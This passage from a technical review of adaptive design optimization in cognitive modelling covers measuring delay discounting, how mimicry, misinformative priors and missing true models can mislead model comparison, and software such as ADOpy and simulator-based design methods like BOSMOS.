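An experimenter who ran only the design the computer ranked best would have found strong evidence for the Bayes–Nash model. The sign that something was missing came from a lower-ranked design. El-Gamal and Palfrey argue that a model with low posterior odds in a small collection can only do worse in a larger one, so it is safe to dismiss. Their argument doesn't make it safe to accept the winning model, which could still lose to a model outside the collection.

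In the Stop-Go game, the same design was the most informative for comparing three models and for comparing four. Researchers cannot count on this, since in the earlier simulation with gambles, questions chosen for two models failed to identify the true model among five. They can find out whether a design is still the most informative only by repeating the calculation with the new model included.

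### Measuring one person is easier than choosing a model

ADO's clearest success with people is in measuring the parameters of a model that is assumed in advance. In *Rapid, precise, and reliable measurement of delay discounting*, Ahn, Gu and colleagues (2020) assumed that everyone discounts hyperbolically and used ADO to measure each person's discount rate, k, and the consistency of their choices. They compared ADO with a staircase method, which uses a simple rule to raise or lower the immediate reward after each choice.

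In the first experiment, 58 students visited the laboratory twice, about a month apart. On each visit they completed two sessions with each method, making 42 hypothetical choices per session. In the second experiment, 35 patients with substance use disorders followed the same procedure in a single visit. In the third, 808 online workers completed two ADO sessions of 20 choices each. Test–retest reliability measures how closely the estimates of the logarithm of k from two sessions agree, where 1 is perfect agreement.

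| Group and method | Highest reliability within a visit | Trials to reach 0.9 | Uncertainty in log k (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, first visit, ADO | 0.961 | 7 | 0.122 |
| Students, first visit, staircase | 0.903 | Not within 42 | 0.413 |
| Students, second visit, ADO | 0.982 | 6 | 0.098 |
| Students, second visit, staircase | 0.946 | 39 | 0.537 |
| Patients, ADO | 0.973 | 11 | 0.073 |
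| Patients, staircase | 0.892 | 27 | 0.371 |
| Online workers, ADO | 0.965 | 11 | 0.339 |

(Two of the staircase rows do not quite add up: one has a maximum above 0.9 but never reaches 0.9, and the other has a maximum below 0.9 but reaches it after 27 trials. The figures are as published, and ADO's lead doesn't depend on them.)

A standard deviation of 0.1 in log k corresponds to an uncertainty of about 10 percent in the discount rate. Ten to twenty trials take one or two minutes, including practice. ADO also estimated the discount rate more independently of the consistency of a person's choices. Among the students, the staircase's estimates of the two were correlated at 0.47 or more, while ADO's were nearly uncorrelated.

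A method can rank a varied group of people very well while measuring each person only roughly, because reliability compares measurement error with the differences between people. Discount rates differ enormously between people. Among the online workers, ADO's reliability was 0.965, even though its estimates were almost as uncertain as the staircase's were among the patients. If 0.339 is the whole error, that reliability requires a standard deviation of about 1.8 in log k between people, or a factor of six in k.

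Agreement fell to about 0.8 between visits a month apart, and ADO reached that level within 10 trials. More questions per session would not have helped much, because two sessions on the same day already agreed almost perfectly. The students' discounting probably changed over the month or varies from day to day.

Estimation is easier partly because nearly every answer can help. For a hyperbolic discounter with a half-value delay of 30 days and the noise level from the earlier examples (s = 0.2 per pound), ten answers to choices near the point of indifference reduce the standard deviation of log k to about 0.13, close to what ADO achieved with the students on their first visit.

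The more alike two models are, the more answers it takes to tell them apart. With all parameters known, about four answers to the best question would on average bring the odds between the hyperbolic and exponential models to 19 to 1. If the hyperbolic model is instead compared with a generalized hyperbola with c = 0.7 and the same half-value delay, their valuations of £100 never differ by more than about £4.25, and reaching the same odds takes about 33 answers. Parameters are always unknown at the start of an experiment, so in practice more answers are needed.

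Estimation also faces a less demanding test than model discrimination. Ahn and colleagues could judge their method by whether it gave the same answer twice, which it can do even if the hyperbolic formula is false. No single hyperbolic discount rate fits the person who valued £100 at £96 after 30 days and £6 after 240. But if ADO chooses similar delays in two sessions, it will produce similar values of k, and the reliability will look excellent.

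## When adaptive questioning favors the wrong model

An adaptive experiment can end with strong evidence for a wrong model. There are three separate causes:

- Mimicry: the true model is on the researcher's list, but a rival can reproduce its predictions so closely that noise decides the result.
- A misinformative prior: the true model is on the list, but the assumed distribution of its parameters doesn't match the people tested, so the analysis expects the wrong answers from it.
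- A missing true model: nothing on the list describes how people respond.

More answers to well-chosen questions overcome mimicry. They also eventually overcome a misinformative prior, unless the prior rules out the true parameters, but the experiment may end long before then. If the true model is not among the candidates, more answers only make the researcher more confident in the candidate that comes closest to it on the questions asked.

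### How free parameters create mimicry

Each free parameter helps a model fit data that some other process produced. For example, the power-exponent curve a·e^(−b·t^c) becomes an ordinary exponential when c = 1, so it can match anything the exponential produces. Pitt and Myung point out in *When a good fit can be bad* that choosing the best-fitting model would be reasonable if data contained no noise. With noisy data, a flexible model may fit best because it can fit almost anything.

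Navarro, Pitt and Myung (2004), in *Assessing the distinguishability of models and the informativeness of data*, measured mimicry by fitting models of forgetting to one another's data. They collected 77 published data sets, which used 25 combinations of delays and numbers of observations. For each combination, they drew random parameters for one model, simulated 1,000 data sets, and fitted all four models to each one. They then compared the best-fit likelihoods of the true model and each rival. The table gives the average difference in their natural logarithms for one typical design, from a 1925 experiment. A value of 0 means the rival fits just as well, and 4.5 means the data are about 90 times as probable under the true model.

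| Model that generated the data | Rival | Average advantage of the true model |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | Power-exponent or sum of exponentials | About 0 |
| Power-exponent | Exponential | 2.2 |
| Sum of exponentials | Exponential | 17.3 |
| Hyperbolic | Sum of exponentials | 4.5 |
| Sum of exponentials | Hyperbolic | 23.5 |

(The hyperbolic formula here is a/(a + t^b), which differs from the one in earlier sections.)

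Mimicry can be mostly one-way. The five-parameter sum of exponentials imitates the hyperbolic curve well, but the hyperbolic curve imitates it badly. If people forget along the hyperbolic curve, that would be hard to show with this experiment. The power-exponent curve has one more parameter than the exponential, but most of the curves it generates still look exponential, so the number of parameters is only a rough guide to how different two models are.

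The number of observations had the largest effect on whether the models could be told apart. In designs with six delays, increasing the observations per delay from 280 to 1,728 raised the advantage of a true sum-of-exponentials model over the hyperbolic model from 3.9 to 94. With 40 observations per delay, going from 5 delays to 13 raised it from 0.7 to 8.6. In 12 of the 25 designs, no pair of models reached an average difference of 10. Navarro and colleagues also found that, for each pair of models, 70 to 81 percent of the real data sets were compatible with both, which helps explain why a century of data had not settled the question. However, they considered the number of delays without searching for the best ones, so their results don't imply that the placement of delays matters little.

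The outcome of a model comparison therefore depends on the questions as well as the people. Broomell, Sloman and colleagues (2019) argue in *Interpreting Model Comparison Requires Understanding Model-Stimulus Relationships* that modelers too often ignore this. They recommend that researchers report how they selected their questions and how well those questions separate the models. An ADO experiment produces one such measure, the expected information gain, for every question, but its accuracy depends on the priors.

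### The penalty for flexibility depends on the prior

The Bayes factor penalizes a flexible model for spreading its probability over many possible results. Suppose one model fixes the chance of recall after some delay at 0.5, and another lets it take any value from 0 to 1 with equal probability. In ten tests, the flexible model gives each of the eleven possible scores a probability of 0.091, while the fixed model gives a score of five a probability of 0.246. The Bayes factor therefore favors the fixed model by a factor of 2.7 if the person gets five right, but favors the flexible model by a factor of 2.1 if the person gets eight right.

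This penalty is fair only if the flexible model's prior describes the people tested. Suppose the flexible model is true, but everyone's chance of recall lies between 0.4 and 0.6. Someone with a chance of 0.6 will score between 3 and 7 about 82 percent of the time, and all of those scores favor the fixed model. The analysis penalizes the true model for predicting scores near 0 and 10, which this population hardly ever produces. The model predicts those scores only because of the prior the researcher chose.

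Sloman and colleagues distinguish two roles of the prior in ADO, as a starting point for learning and as a forecast of how people will respond. A vague prior can be a sensible starting point, since the data will soon outweigh it, but using it as a forecast involves a strong assumption. For example, a flat prior on a forgetting rate implies that very fast forgetters are as common as slow ones.

The power and exponential models show how much this can matter. One apparently neutral prior is flat, making all values of a and b from 0 to 1 equally likely. Another spreads each model's predictions as widely as possible. Under this second prior, a follows a Beta(2, 1) distribution in both models, while b follows Beta(1, 4) in the power model and Beta(1, 80) in the exponential model. The table shows the average chance of recall that each prior implies.

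| Assumed prior | Model | 1 second | 10 seconds | 40 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat over parameters | Power | 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Flat over parameters | Exponential | 0.32 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Spread over predictions | Power | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Spread over predictions | Exponential | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.45 |

The exponential model predicts less recall than the power model at all three delays with flat priors, but more with the other priors. The same remembered word is therefore evidence for the power model in the first analysis and against it in the second.

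Suppose the researcher uses the flat priors, while the people tested follow the exponential model with parameters from the other distribution. Testing recall after 40 seconds is close to the best first question under flat priors, because the power model predicts some recall and the exponential model almost none. If the person remembers the word, the odds shift towards the power model by a factor of about ten. The people tested remember it 45 percent of the time, and forgetting it shifts the odds back by a factor of only 1.14, so the answer to the question ADO chose is, on average, strong evidence for the wrong model.

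The opposite mismatch can also favor the wrong model. Suppose the researcher assumes the prior that spreads the predictions, but the population forgets exponentially, with rates uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 per second. Ninety percent of these people have rates above 0.1 per second, but the assumed prior gives such rates a probability of about 1 in 4,600. The highest-scoring first delay is close to 10 seconds, where these people forget the word 95 percent of the time, and each failure at that delay on the first question raises the odds of the power model by 37 percent. A question at 1 second would help reveal how quickly they forget, but it scores only about a quarter as high because the score depends on how well a question separates the models and gives no direct credit for correcting the parameters.

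Sloman and colleagues describe this as a conflict between exploiting what the experimenter believes about the models and exploring whether those beliefs are right. They also show how a wrong prior can make the experimenter's beliefs move further, though not necessarily towards the truth. Let Y₀ be the answers of the people actually tested and Y₁ the answers the assumed prior predicts. The average movement in the experimenter's beliefs after design d is

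H(Y₀|d) + D(Y₀|d ‖ Y₁|d) + hindsight

The first term is the entropy of people's answers. The second, called surprisal, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the real answers and the predicted ones. It is never negative and grows as the predictions get worse. Hindsight is the average log probability of the answer under the candidates, weighted by each candidate's probability after the update.

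### Eight hundred simulated experiments

To test how ADO behaves under such a mismatch, Sloman and colleagues ran 800 simulated experiments comparing the power and exponential models. In half of them, the simulated people's parameters came from the flat distribution, while the analysis assumed the one that spreads the predictions. In the other half, they swapped the two distributions. Each model generated the data equally often, and both started with a probability of 0.5 in every experiment.

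Every experiment had 100 trials. ADO could choose any whole-second delay from 0 to 100 seconds, while the comparison design used each of the ten conventional delays from 0 to 99 seconds ten times, in random order. For each combination of population, true model and method, the researchers ran 100 experiments with newly drawn parameters.

With both kinds of mismatch, inference at first favored the wrong model, and this error was worse with ADO than with fixed delays. Inference recovered faster when the analysis assumed flat priors, possibly because unexpected answers change its conclusions faster under those priors. But the populations also differed, so the simulations can't establish why.

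The size of ADO's disadvantage depends on how the methods are scored. The main comparison uses the average logarithm of the true model's probability, which drops sharply when a method is confidently wrong. Suppose one method gives the true model a probability of 0.99 in nine experiments and 0.0001 in the tenth, while another gives it 0.6 every time. The first has the higher average probability, 0.89 against 0.6, but the lower average logarithm, −0.93 against −0.51. ADO compares better when the researchers average the plain probabilities, because its results tend to be more extreme in both directions. The logarithm is a good choice if a confident error would mislead later research, but a researcher who only wants to pick the more likely model might weigh the results differently.

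The mismatches were also large. In the flat exponential population, half the people lose at least 39 percent of their remaining memories every second, which is implausible for anyone in an ordinary memory experiment. The reverse case is more worrying, because a researcher could easily choose flat priors for both models to treat them fairly. A milder mismatch had briefly misled ADO in the 2009 simulation. All 800 experiments used mismatched priors, so they don't show how small a mismatch has to be before ADO regains its advantage.

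### Why parameter estimation suffers less

ADO kept its advantage when the same researchers used it to estimate parameters. In one set of simulations, they estimated a person's ability θ from answers to questions of difficulty x, where the chance of a correct answer was 0.2 + 0.8/(1 + e^(−2.72(θ − x))). They compared 31 adaptive questions with a fixed list of 31 difficulties, running 1,000 experiments for each combination of method, population and prior. In some experiments, the prior set the average ability two standard deviations too high or too low. ADO with a wrong prior still outperformed the fixed list with the right one.

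Another 1,600 simulated experiments estimated the parameters of the power model of forgetting. ADO did better than the fixed delays under each of the four kinds of prior. Here, though, the prior mattered more than the method, since the fixed delays with the right prior generally beat ADO with a mismatched prior or one that spread the predictions. ADO could also choose from 101 delays, while the fixed design had only ten, so part of ADO's lead may come from the wider choice.

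Estimation is more robust to a wrong prior because the predictions for each value of θ don't depend on the prior. A wrong prior only gives the true value too little weight at the start, and ordinary answers correct that. For the same reason, broad parameter priors usually helped in the ability tests, even when they didn't match the population.

However, estimating a parameter is not always safe. If a clinic wants to know a patient's discount rate but not how consistent their choices are, the prediction for each discount rate is also an average over all the levels of consistency the prior allows. Sloman and colleagues point out that the risks of model discrimination then apply, because the discount rate alone doesn't determine the probability of each answer.

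### Remedies for a wrong prior

One remedy is to estimate the parameters first, as in the 80-trial discounting experiment. This requires many extra trials, though, and in some settings, such as an unpleasant medical test, researchers could not ask for 60 more responses.

An estimation phase only partly solves the problem, because a prior that is ten times too wide still makes the model's average likelihood about ten times too low. Evidence from later questions can outweigh that factor but not remove it. The experimenter can largely avoid it by resetting the models to equal probabilities after the estimation phase and keeping only the updated parameter distributions, but this discards the evidence the first answers gave for or against each model.

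A second approach is to learn the prior from earlier participants. Kim and colleagues' version, hierarchical adaptive design optimization, treats each person's parameters as a draw from a population and estimates that population from everyone tested so far. This estimate becomes the prior for the next person. During a session the computer updates only that person's parameters, as in ordinary ADO, and can do the slower calculation for the whole population between sessions.

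The researchers tested the method with simulated eye examinations that measured how much contrast a person needs to see stripes of different widths. The simulations used results from 147 real tests, 67 of them on eyes with amblyopia, a condition that reduces spatial acuity. Each session treated 146 of the tests as already complete and simulated the remaining one. They repeated the whole procedure ten times.

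Ordinary ADO needed 53 trials to identify 90 percent of the amblyopic eyes, and the hierarchical version needed 30. After 30 trials, the average error in the parameters was 3.1 decibels for the hierarchical version and 4.9 for ordinary ADO. A learned prior with random questions provided more information than ADO with a vague prior for roughly the first third of a 100-trial session, and less after that. A learned prior based on only four earlier people performed no worse than ordinary ADO, though Kim and colleagues caution that this may not hold for more complicated models.

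These results concern parameter estimation, but the same idea should help with the kind of mismatch in the 800 experiments. The researcher can fit every candidate model to the earlier participants' data and learn a separate distribution of parameters for each model. Even a false model then starts with the parameter values that best match real people's responses, so the comparison depends less on arbitrary assumptions about how fast people forget. This approach would also have avoided the fault of the 2009 memory experiment, which treated five people as one. Kim and colleagues give a version of their criterion for choosing among models, but it assumes that one model generates everybody's data, and the experiments on risk and delay make that assumption doubtful. Learning from earlier participants can also be unfair, as in an educational test where one student's questions would depend on how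 other students did.

Total entropy, which the statistician Borth proposed in 1975, avoids a separate estimation phase by rewarding information about the models and their parameters together:

U(d) = I(M; Y|d) + Σ_m p(m) I(Θ; Y|m, d)

The first term is the usual score for model discrimination, and the second is the average information about the parameters within each model.

Sloman and colleagues repeated their model-selection simulations with total entropy, hoping it would balance the two aims more efficiently than a fixed schedule. It seemed to help when the analysis assumed the prior that spreads the predictions, but it made the results worse when the analysis assumed flat priors. A likely reason is that both terms in total entropy still use the assumed prior to predict the answers. Total entropy counts information about parameters, but wrong predictions can also lead to wrong estimates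 of which question would be most informative about them.

The researchers also suggest adding an explicit reward for exploration, which they have not tested:

U(d) = I(M; Y|d) + H(Y|d)

The added term is the entropy of the predicted answer, so the criterion favors questions whose answers are hard to predict. The idea comes from upper-confidence-bound methods, which try uncertain options early and turn to the apparently best ones later. In the formula as written, the exploration term is always at least as large as the mutual information, because mutual information can't exceed the entropy of the answer. Response noise also keeps the exploration term from fading as the experimenter learns. A question for which every model predicts random answers scores 1 bit even though it teaches nothing, while a question that has a predicted entropy of 0.9 bits and provides 0.05 bits about the model scores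 only 0.95. Any practical version would have to separate noise from uncertainty about the parameters, or give the exploration term less weight over time.

Simulating the experiment in advance takes less effort than any of these changes. Sloman and colleagues advise researchers to keep the planned prior fixed, generate data from several populations, and check that the analysis still finds the true model. A few hundred runs would have revealed both mismatches described above before anyone was tested. The check covers only the populations that the researcher thinks to include, but it is the only remedy here that can show that the planned experiment should not be run.

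### When the true model is missing

Even a perfect prior over parameters cannot help if every formula being compared is wrong. For example, suppose a person's valuation of £100 falls at a steady rate towards a floor of £15 and reaches £50 after 120 days. The researcher knows that the half-value delay is 120 days, but compares only exponential and hyperbolic discounting.

| Delay of the £100 | The person's valuation | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
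|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | £70 | £71 | £67 |
| 480 days | £17 | £6 | £20 |

The exponential model is closer to the person at 60 days, but the hyperbolic model is closer at 480 days. With the earlier noise level of s = 0.2 per pound, a hundred choices between £69 now and £100 in 60 days would typically favor the exponential model by about 30 to 1. Twenty choices between £13 now and £100 in 480 days would typically favor the hyperbolic model by about 70,000 to 1.

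ADO would choose the longer delay, where the candidate models differ most, and would strongly favor the hyperbolic model. Each result correctly identifies the better of two wrong models for one kind of question. This is why Broomell and colleagues' advice to report how the questions were selected matters so much when the list of candidates may be incomplete.

It takes many more answers to detect that the hyperbolic model fits poorly than to favor it over the exponential model. The hyperbolic model predicts that the person will wait for the £100 in 480 days 80 percent of the time, while the true figure is 71 percent. That gap reaches two standard errors only after more than 70 answers to this question, whereas the odds against the exponential model typically pass 1,000 to 1 after about 13 answers. An experimenter who stops once one model is probable enough will usually stop too early to see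 that the favored model is also wrong.

The simulations of Navarro and colleagues suggest a way to detect a model that beats every rival but is still a poor account of the data. Generating many data sets from a model shows how well it normally fits its own data and how well its rivals fit them. If the real data give a combination of fits that the model practically never produces, the model is probably a poor account. Navarro and colleagues made the test lenient to catch large errors and ignore small ones, rejecting a model only when the fits fell in the most extreme thousandth of a percent. The test still needs data from questions on which the model fails, and ADO might not select them.

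### Choosing data for a model that is known to be wrong

Fitting a straight line to a curve shows how informative questions can hide a model's failure. In this example, the true relation is y = 1 + 2x − 0.5x², for x between −4 and 4. If the relation were a straight line, measuring at the two ends would determine its slope and height most precisely. Measurements there give about −15 and 1, and the line through those points is y = −7 + 2x. It fits the data perfectly, yet its average squared error over the range is 34. The best possible straight line, y = −1.67 + 2x, has an average squared error of 5.7.

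Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2026), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, used this curve as one of three tests of adaptive design with a wrong model. They divide the error at any point into parts. If f* is the truth, f̄ the best prediction the model can make, and f̂ the prediction after fitting, then

(f̂ − f*)² = (f̄ − f*)² + (f̂ − f̄)² + 2(f̄ − f*)(f̂ − f̄)

The first part comes from the wrong model, and no data can reduce it. The second comes from imperfect estimation. The last depends on whether the two errors are in the same direction. For example, if the truth is 10 and the best available prediction is 12, fitted values of 11 and 13 are both 1 away from the best prediction, but their squared errors are 1 and 9.

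Tang and colleagues propose two criteria based on this division. R-I multiplies the expected information gain by a factor that is larger for questions similar to those on which the researcher will later use the model. R-IDeA also gives priority to questions where new data should stop the two errors from adding up. Since the truth is unknown, R-IDeA fits a second curve to the same data while keeping it away from the main one, then gives priority to questions on which the two curves disagree.

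The mathematical argument for this last step has a gap. The paper argues that if the fitted and best predictions are far enough apart, the two errors must point in the same direction, but distance does not determine direction. For example, if the truth is 0, the best prediction is 1 and the fitted prediction is −5, the distance is 6 and the errors point in opposite directions. The evidence for R-IDeA therefore has to come from the experiments.

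| Test | What was wrong with the model | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Curve fitting, 10 measurements | A straight line for a curved relation | R-IDeA had the lowest error, followed by R-I; standard adaptive design did worse than random choice |
| Locating two sound sources, 30 measurements | Wrong source strength and background level | R-IDeA had the lowest error; the errors of standard design and R-I rose slightly as data accumulated |
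| Timing of blood samples, 10 measurements | Two routes of drug absorption instead of one | R-IDeA had the lowest error |

In the curve-fitting test, all the methods ended with similar errors when the model was right, so the new criteria did little harm there. In the tests with sound sources and blood samples, R-IDeA chose the least representative questions of any method and still predicted best, so good prediction evidently depends on more than choosing questions that resemble the later ones.

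These results hold for well-chosen values of two tuning parameters, the weights the criterion gives to representativeness and to the disagreement between the curves. With a low weight on representativeness, R-IDeA did worse than random choice in the blood-sample test and in a harder version of the curve-fitting test. With a high weight, it did worse than random choice in locating the sound sources. Tang and colleagues have no automatic way to choose the weights, and a researcher who doesn't know the truth can't choose them by comparing the errors afterwards.

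The study also measures how well one wrong model predicts, which is a different problem from choosing among several models. R-IDeA might improve that choice, or it might only improve the predictions of a model the researcher has already chosen. A simpler precaution for model discrimination is to include a few questions that ADO would not have picked. In the straight-line example, one measurement at x = 0 would give about 1, whereas the line through the two ends predicts −7.

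## Software, and models whose probabilities cannot be computed

Free software can run the ADO loop, but most of it chooses questions to estimate the parameters of a single model, so researchers who want to discriminate between models have to add their own code. Some models have response probabilities that cannot be calculated directly. For these, researchers have to estimate how informative each question is from simulated responses.

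### How ADOpy works

The best-known package is ADOpy, written in Python by Jaeyeong Yang at Seoul National University, who worked with the Ohio State group. Myung, Pitt and colleagues (2019), in *Optimizing the Design of an Experiment using the ADOpy Package*, say that users need only modest programming experience and don't have to understand how the algorithm computes its results. The experimenter describes the experiment with three Python classes:

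- A Task lists the design variables and the kinds of response. In a discounting experiment, these are the two amounts, the two delays and the person's choice.
- A Model lists the parameters and contains a function that returns the logarithm of a response's probability, given a design and parameter values.
- An Engine combines one Task and one Model with three grids, which contain the designs to consider, the possible parameter values and the possible responses.

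The Engine builds the table of response probabilities described earlier and uses it to compute the mutual information between the response and the parameters for each design. On each trial, the experimenter's program calls `get_design` for the best question, shows it to the participant, and passes the answer to `update`, which applies Bayes' rule to the parameter grid. `get_design` can also return a random question, so the same program can run a comparison group without ADO.

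The PyPI page for *ADOpy* lists three built-in tasks. One measures how a person's accuracy rises with stimulus strength, another measures delay discounting, and the third involves choices under risk and ambiguity (not knowing the exact probabilities). There is also example code for PsychoPy, a free program for running psychology experiments.

The latest release, version 0.4.1, dates from 28 October 2021, according to piwheels' *adopy*. The developers seem to have changed the code as recently as early 2025, judging by the repository statistics in Ecosyste.ms' *adopy / adopy*. But the standard installation command installs the 2021 release, so a laboratory should test that release with its current versions of Python and related software before recruiting participants.

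### Comparing models with ADOpy

In *Tutorial Session as part of 41st Annual Meeting of Cognitive Science Society*, Myung, Pitt and colleagues describe ADO as a method for both estimating parameters and discriminating between models. The documentation shows that ADOpy's Engine only estimates parameters. It accepts one Model, scores questions by what they reveal about that model's parameters, and doesn't store probabilities for rival models.

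A researcher can still use the package to discriminate between models by creating one Engine per model, all with the same designs and responses. For every question, each Engine provides its model's prediction, averaged over the current parameter probabilities, and the entropy of that prediction. Computing the mutual-information score for models requires only these values and the probability of each model.

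Combining the outputs of a hyperbolic and an exponential Engine gives the same 0.13 bits as before for the choice between £13 now and £100 in 120 days, with a half-value delay of either 30 or 10 days. As in the earlier loop, the researcher's code has to update the models' probabilities before it passes the answer to the Engines.

A single Engine with the model's identity entered as one more parameter, with the value 1 for hyperbolic and 2 for exponential, would maximize total entropy. That measure also counts information about the models' other parameters, and maximizing it gave no consistent advantage in the simulations by Sloman and colleagues. Their published code is another starting point for using ADO for model selection.

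### Other packages

The DARC (delayed and risky choice) Toolbox runs inside PsychoPy. Its GitHub page, *The DARC Toolbox*, lists six models of delay discounting, three of risky choice, and one for rewards that are both delayed and risky. The toolbox can fit several models to one person's answers, but it chooses questions that are informative about parameters. Researchers can also insert their own questions among the adaptive ones, so it is easy to include a few that ADO would not have picked.

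DARC is built on badapted, a more general package that researchers can extend to other tasks. According to PyPI's *BADAPTED*, they supply a table with one row per candidate question and a model that returns the probability of each choice. The function that selects the next question takes one model at a time, and badapted uses parameter values sampled from the prior instead of a parameter grid.

Researchers should check that its example prior suits their participants before copying it. The prior gives the logarithm of a hyperbolic discount rate a mean of −4.5 and a standard deviation of 1. If delays are in days, this implies that the median delay at which a reward loses half its value is 90 days, and that about two thirds of people have a delay between 33 and 245 days. The prior would be misinformative for a group of people who discount much faster. The latest releases of badapted and DARC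 were both more than four years old by May 2024, according to Ecosyste.ms' *pypi.org "adaptive design" keyword*.

Newer packages serve other purposes. The University of Jena's *New Open-Source Python Package Simplifies Computerized Adaptive Testing (CAT)* introduces adaptivetesting, which matches the difficulty of test questions to a person's estimated ability. CAPE-Lab's *MIDDoE* describes a package that can design experiments to separate rival models of dynamic systems, not of human choice. One criterion in its source code maximizes the separation between pairs of models, an approach the Ohio State group avoided because it becomes awkward with more than two candidates.

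### How quickly a grid grows

Ecosyste.ms' *AdaptiveDesignOptimization* describes another grid-based package, written in Julia, which also estimates only parameters. Its example is a model of risky choice with four parameters. Ten values for each parameter give 10,000 combinations. With 100 pairs of gambles and two possible answers to each, the table of response probabilities has 2 million entries, which take up 8 megabytes at ADOpy's default of 4 bytes per entry.

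Those 100 pairs are a tiny sample of the possible questions. Each gamble has three outcomes, so describing it takes three amounts and two probabilities (the third probability follows from the other two). A pair therefore has ten numbers to set. With ten values for each, there are 10 billion pairs, and the table needs 200 trillion entries, or 800 terabytes. One more parameter with ten values would raise that to 8,000 terabytes. Adding another model increases the total much less, since it only adds a table of its own.

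The Julia example avoids the problem by generating 1,000 random pairs and keeping 100 in which the two gambles have similar payoffs. This is reasonable for parameter estimation, where many questions are useful, but riskier for model discrimination, where useful questions can be rare. For the two weighting functions that Cavagnaro and colleagues compared, a random sample of 100 of their pairs would contain only three or four useful questions on average.

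Using fewer parameter values can also make estimates look more certain than they should. In the Julia example, the simulated person's first parameter is −1, but the nearest values on the grid are −1.11 and −0.67. As answers accumulate, nearly all the probability will usually go to one grid value. The package's output will then show almost no uncertainty about the parameter, even though the estimate is off by at least 0.11.

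### Learning the value of a question from simulations

Even an enormous table requires a formula for the probability of each response, and a simulator model doesn't have a usable one. A researcher can run the model and get a response, but can't calculate how probable that response was. This often happens when behavior depends on unobserved steps. Suppose that before each of 30 choices a person is in one of two hidden states, either exploring or sticking with what has worked. There are about a billion possible sequences of states, and the probability of the 30 choices is a sum over all of them, which can be computed with a shortcut for only some models.

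*Designing optimal behavioral experiments using machine learning* explains how to estimate mutual information without calculating these probabilities:

1. Take a candidate design and simulate many experiments with it, each time drawing a model and its parameters from the prior.
2. Train a neural network on genuine pairs, each consisting of a model and the responses it produced, and on shuffled pairs, in which the responses come from a different simulation.
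3. Estimate the design's mutual information from the network's outputs on new simulations.
4. Repeat this for other designs, and keep the one with the highest estimate.

The network gives a number T(m, y) for each pair of model and responses. Training adjusts it to make the right-hand side of this inequality as large as possible:

I(M; Y|d) ≥ average of T(m, y) over genuine pairs − average of e^(T(m, y) − 1) over shuffled pairs

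The right-hand side reaches the true mutual information when T(m, y) = 1 + ln[p(m|y, d)/p(m)], so the network has to learn how much each response should change the probability of each model. The result is in nats, and dividing by 0.693 converts it to bits.

For the choice between £13 now and £100 in 120 days, with a known half-value delay of 30 days, the mutual information was 0.27 bits. A perfectly trained network scores that amount. A network that has learned nothing and always gives 1 scores 1 − 1 = 0. A network that doubled the logarithm in every case, overstating the evidence, would score only 0.04 bits, because the exponential term heavily penalizes high outputs on shuffled pairs. Better training therefore brings the estimate up towards the true value. A network could still score too high on simulations it has memorized, so the final estimate uses new ones.

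The researchers search for the best design with Bayesian optimization, which fits a surface to the scores of the designs tried so far and uses that surface to choose the next one. If the network learns some designs more easily than others, the highest estimate might go to a design whose true value is slightly below the best.

After the experiment, the researchers use the same network to analyze the data. The posterior probability of a model is p(m)·e^(T(m, y) − 1). If the person in the example waits, a perfectly trained network outputs about 1.46 for the hyperbolic model, so its posterior is 0.5 × e^0.46, or 0.80. Networks trained from different random starting points can give quite different answers, so the researchers averaged the results of 50. A network trained only on simulated behavior may also be unreliable when people behave in a way that none of the models would produce.

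### A test with 326 people

The researchers tried out their method on bandit tasks, in which a person repeatedly picks one of several options and each option pays out with its own unknown probability. To do well, the person has to balance trying new options against returning to good ones. Each block had three options and 30 choices. The researchers compared three simulator models:

- In the win-stay model, people tend to repeat a choice that paid out. Otherwise they choose each option with the probability that it is the best one, given what they have seen.
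- In the sticky model, people usually take the option with the best record and otherwise explore at random. They may also have a tendency to repeat their last choice or to avoid it.
- In the hidden-state model, people switch between exploring and exploiting, depending on their previous state and the rewards they have received.

The design consisted of the payout probabilities. To discriminate between the models, the computer chose approximately 0, 0 and 0.6 for one block and 1, 1 and 0 for the other. Earlier experiments had mostly used less extreme values. When two options always pay, a person gains nothing by switching between them, so switching reveals a tendency to avoid repetition. With random payouts, the same switch could be a reaction to a loss.

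In simulations, these designs recovered the true model considerably better than ten baseline designs with randomly drawn probabilities. Such a comparison also shows whether optimization is worthwhile. According to *Computational optimization of associative learning experiments*, it helps little when responses are very noisy under every design, or when a hand-made design already separates the models almost perfectly.

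The researchers then recruited 326 people online and randomly assigned them to the optimized or baseline designs. Each person completed two blocks for model discrimination and three for parameter estimation. In the optimized group, the first two blocks determined which model's designs the person got in the last three, but the task did not adapt after individual choices.

The optimized designs tended to leave less uncertainty about which model described a person and about that model's parameters. They also separated the effects of different parameters better, as parameter estimates were significantly less correlated in all three models. However, the two groups' results differed on which models describe people.

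| Best model for the participant | Optimized designs | Baseline designs |
|---|---|---|
| Win-stay | 62 (37%) | 57 (36%) |
| Sticky | 75 (45%) | 22 (14%) |
| Hidden-state | 29 (18%) | 81 (51%) |

People were assigned to the groups at random, so about the same share of each group should follow each model. A difference this large would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 experiments. If the optimized designs classified everyone correctly, the baseline designs must have misclassified more than two thirds of the people who follow the sticky model. The researchers suggest another explanation, that people's strategies depend on how reliable the rewards are. It's also possible that none of the models is right and each set of designs favors whichever model comes closest on its tasks.

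The lower uncertainty therefore doesn't prove that the optimized designs gave more accurate answers. The researchers propose reinterpreting earlier studies, in which a simpler win-stay model had described most people best. Their own baseline group is a reason for caution, because it shows how much the best-fitting model can depend on the payout probabilities.

### Choosing questions for simulator models during the experiment

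This kind of network is hard to use in the ADO loop because each answer changes the probabilities of the models and parameters. A network trained on simulations from the old probabilities has to be trained again. *Online simulator-based experimental design for cognitive model selection* presents BOSMOS, a method that avoids this retraining.

BOSMOS represents current beliefs by a set of particles, each of which is one model with one set of parameter values. To score a question, the computer simulates responses from many particles and estimates

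U(d) = H(Y|d) − average of H(Y|m, θ, d)

The first term is the entropy of all the simulated responses together, and the second is the average entropy of each particle's responses. This is total entropy again, estimated from simulations. After the real response, the computer runs more simulations to update the particles.

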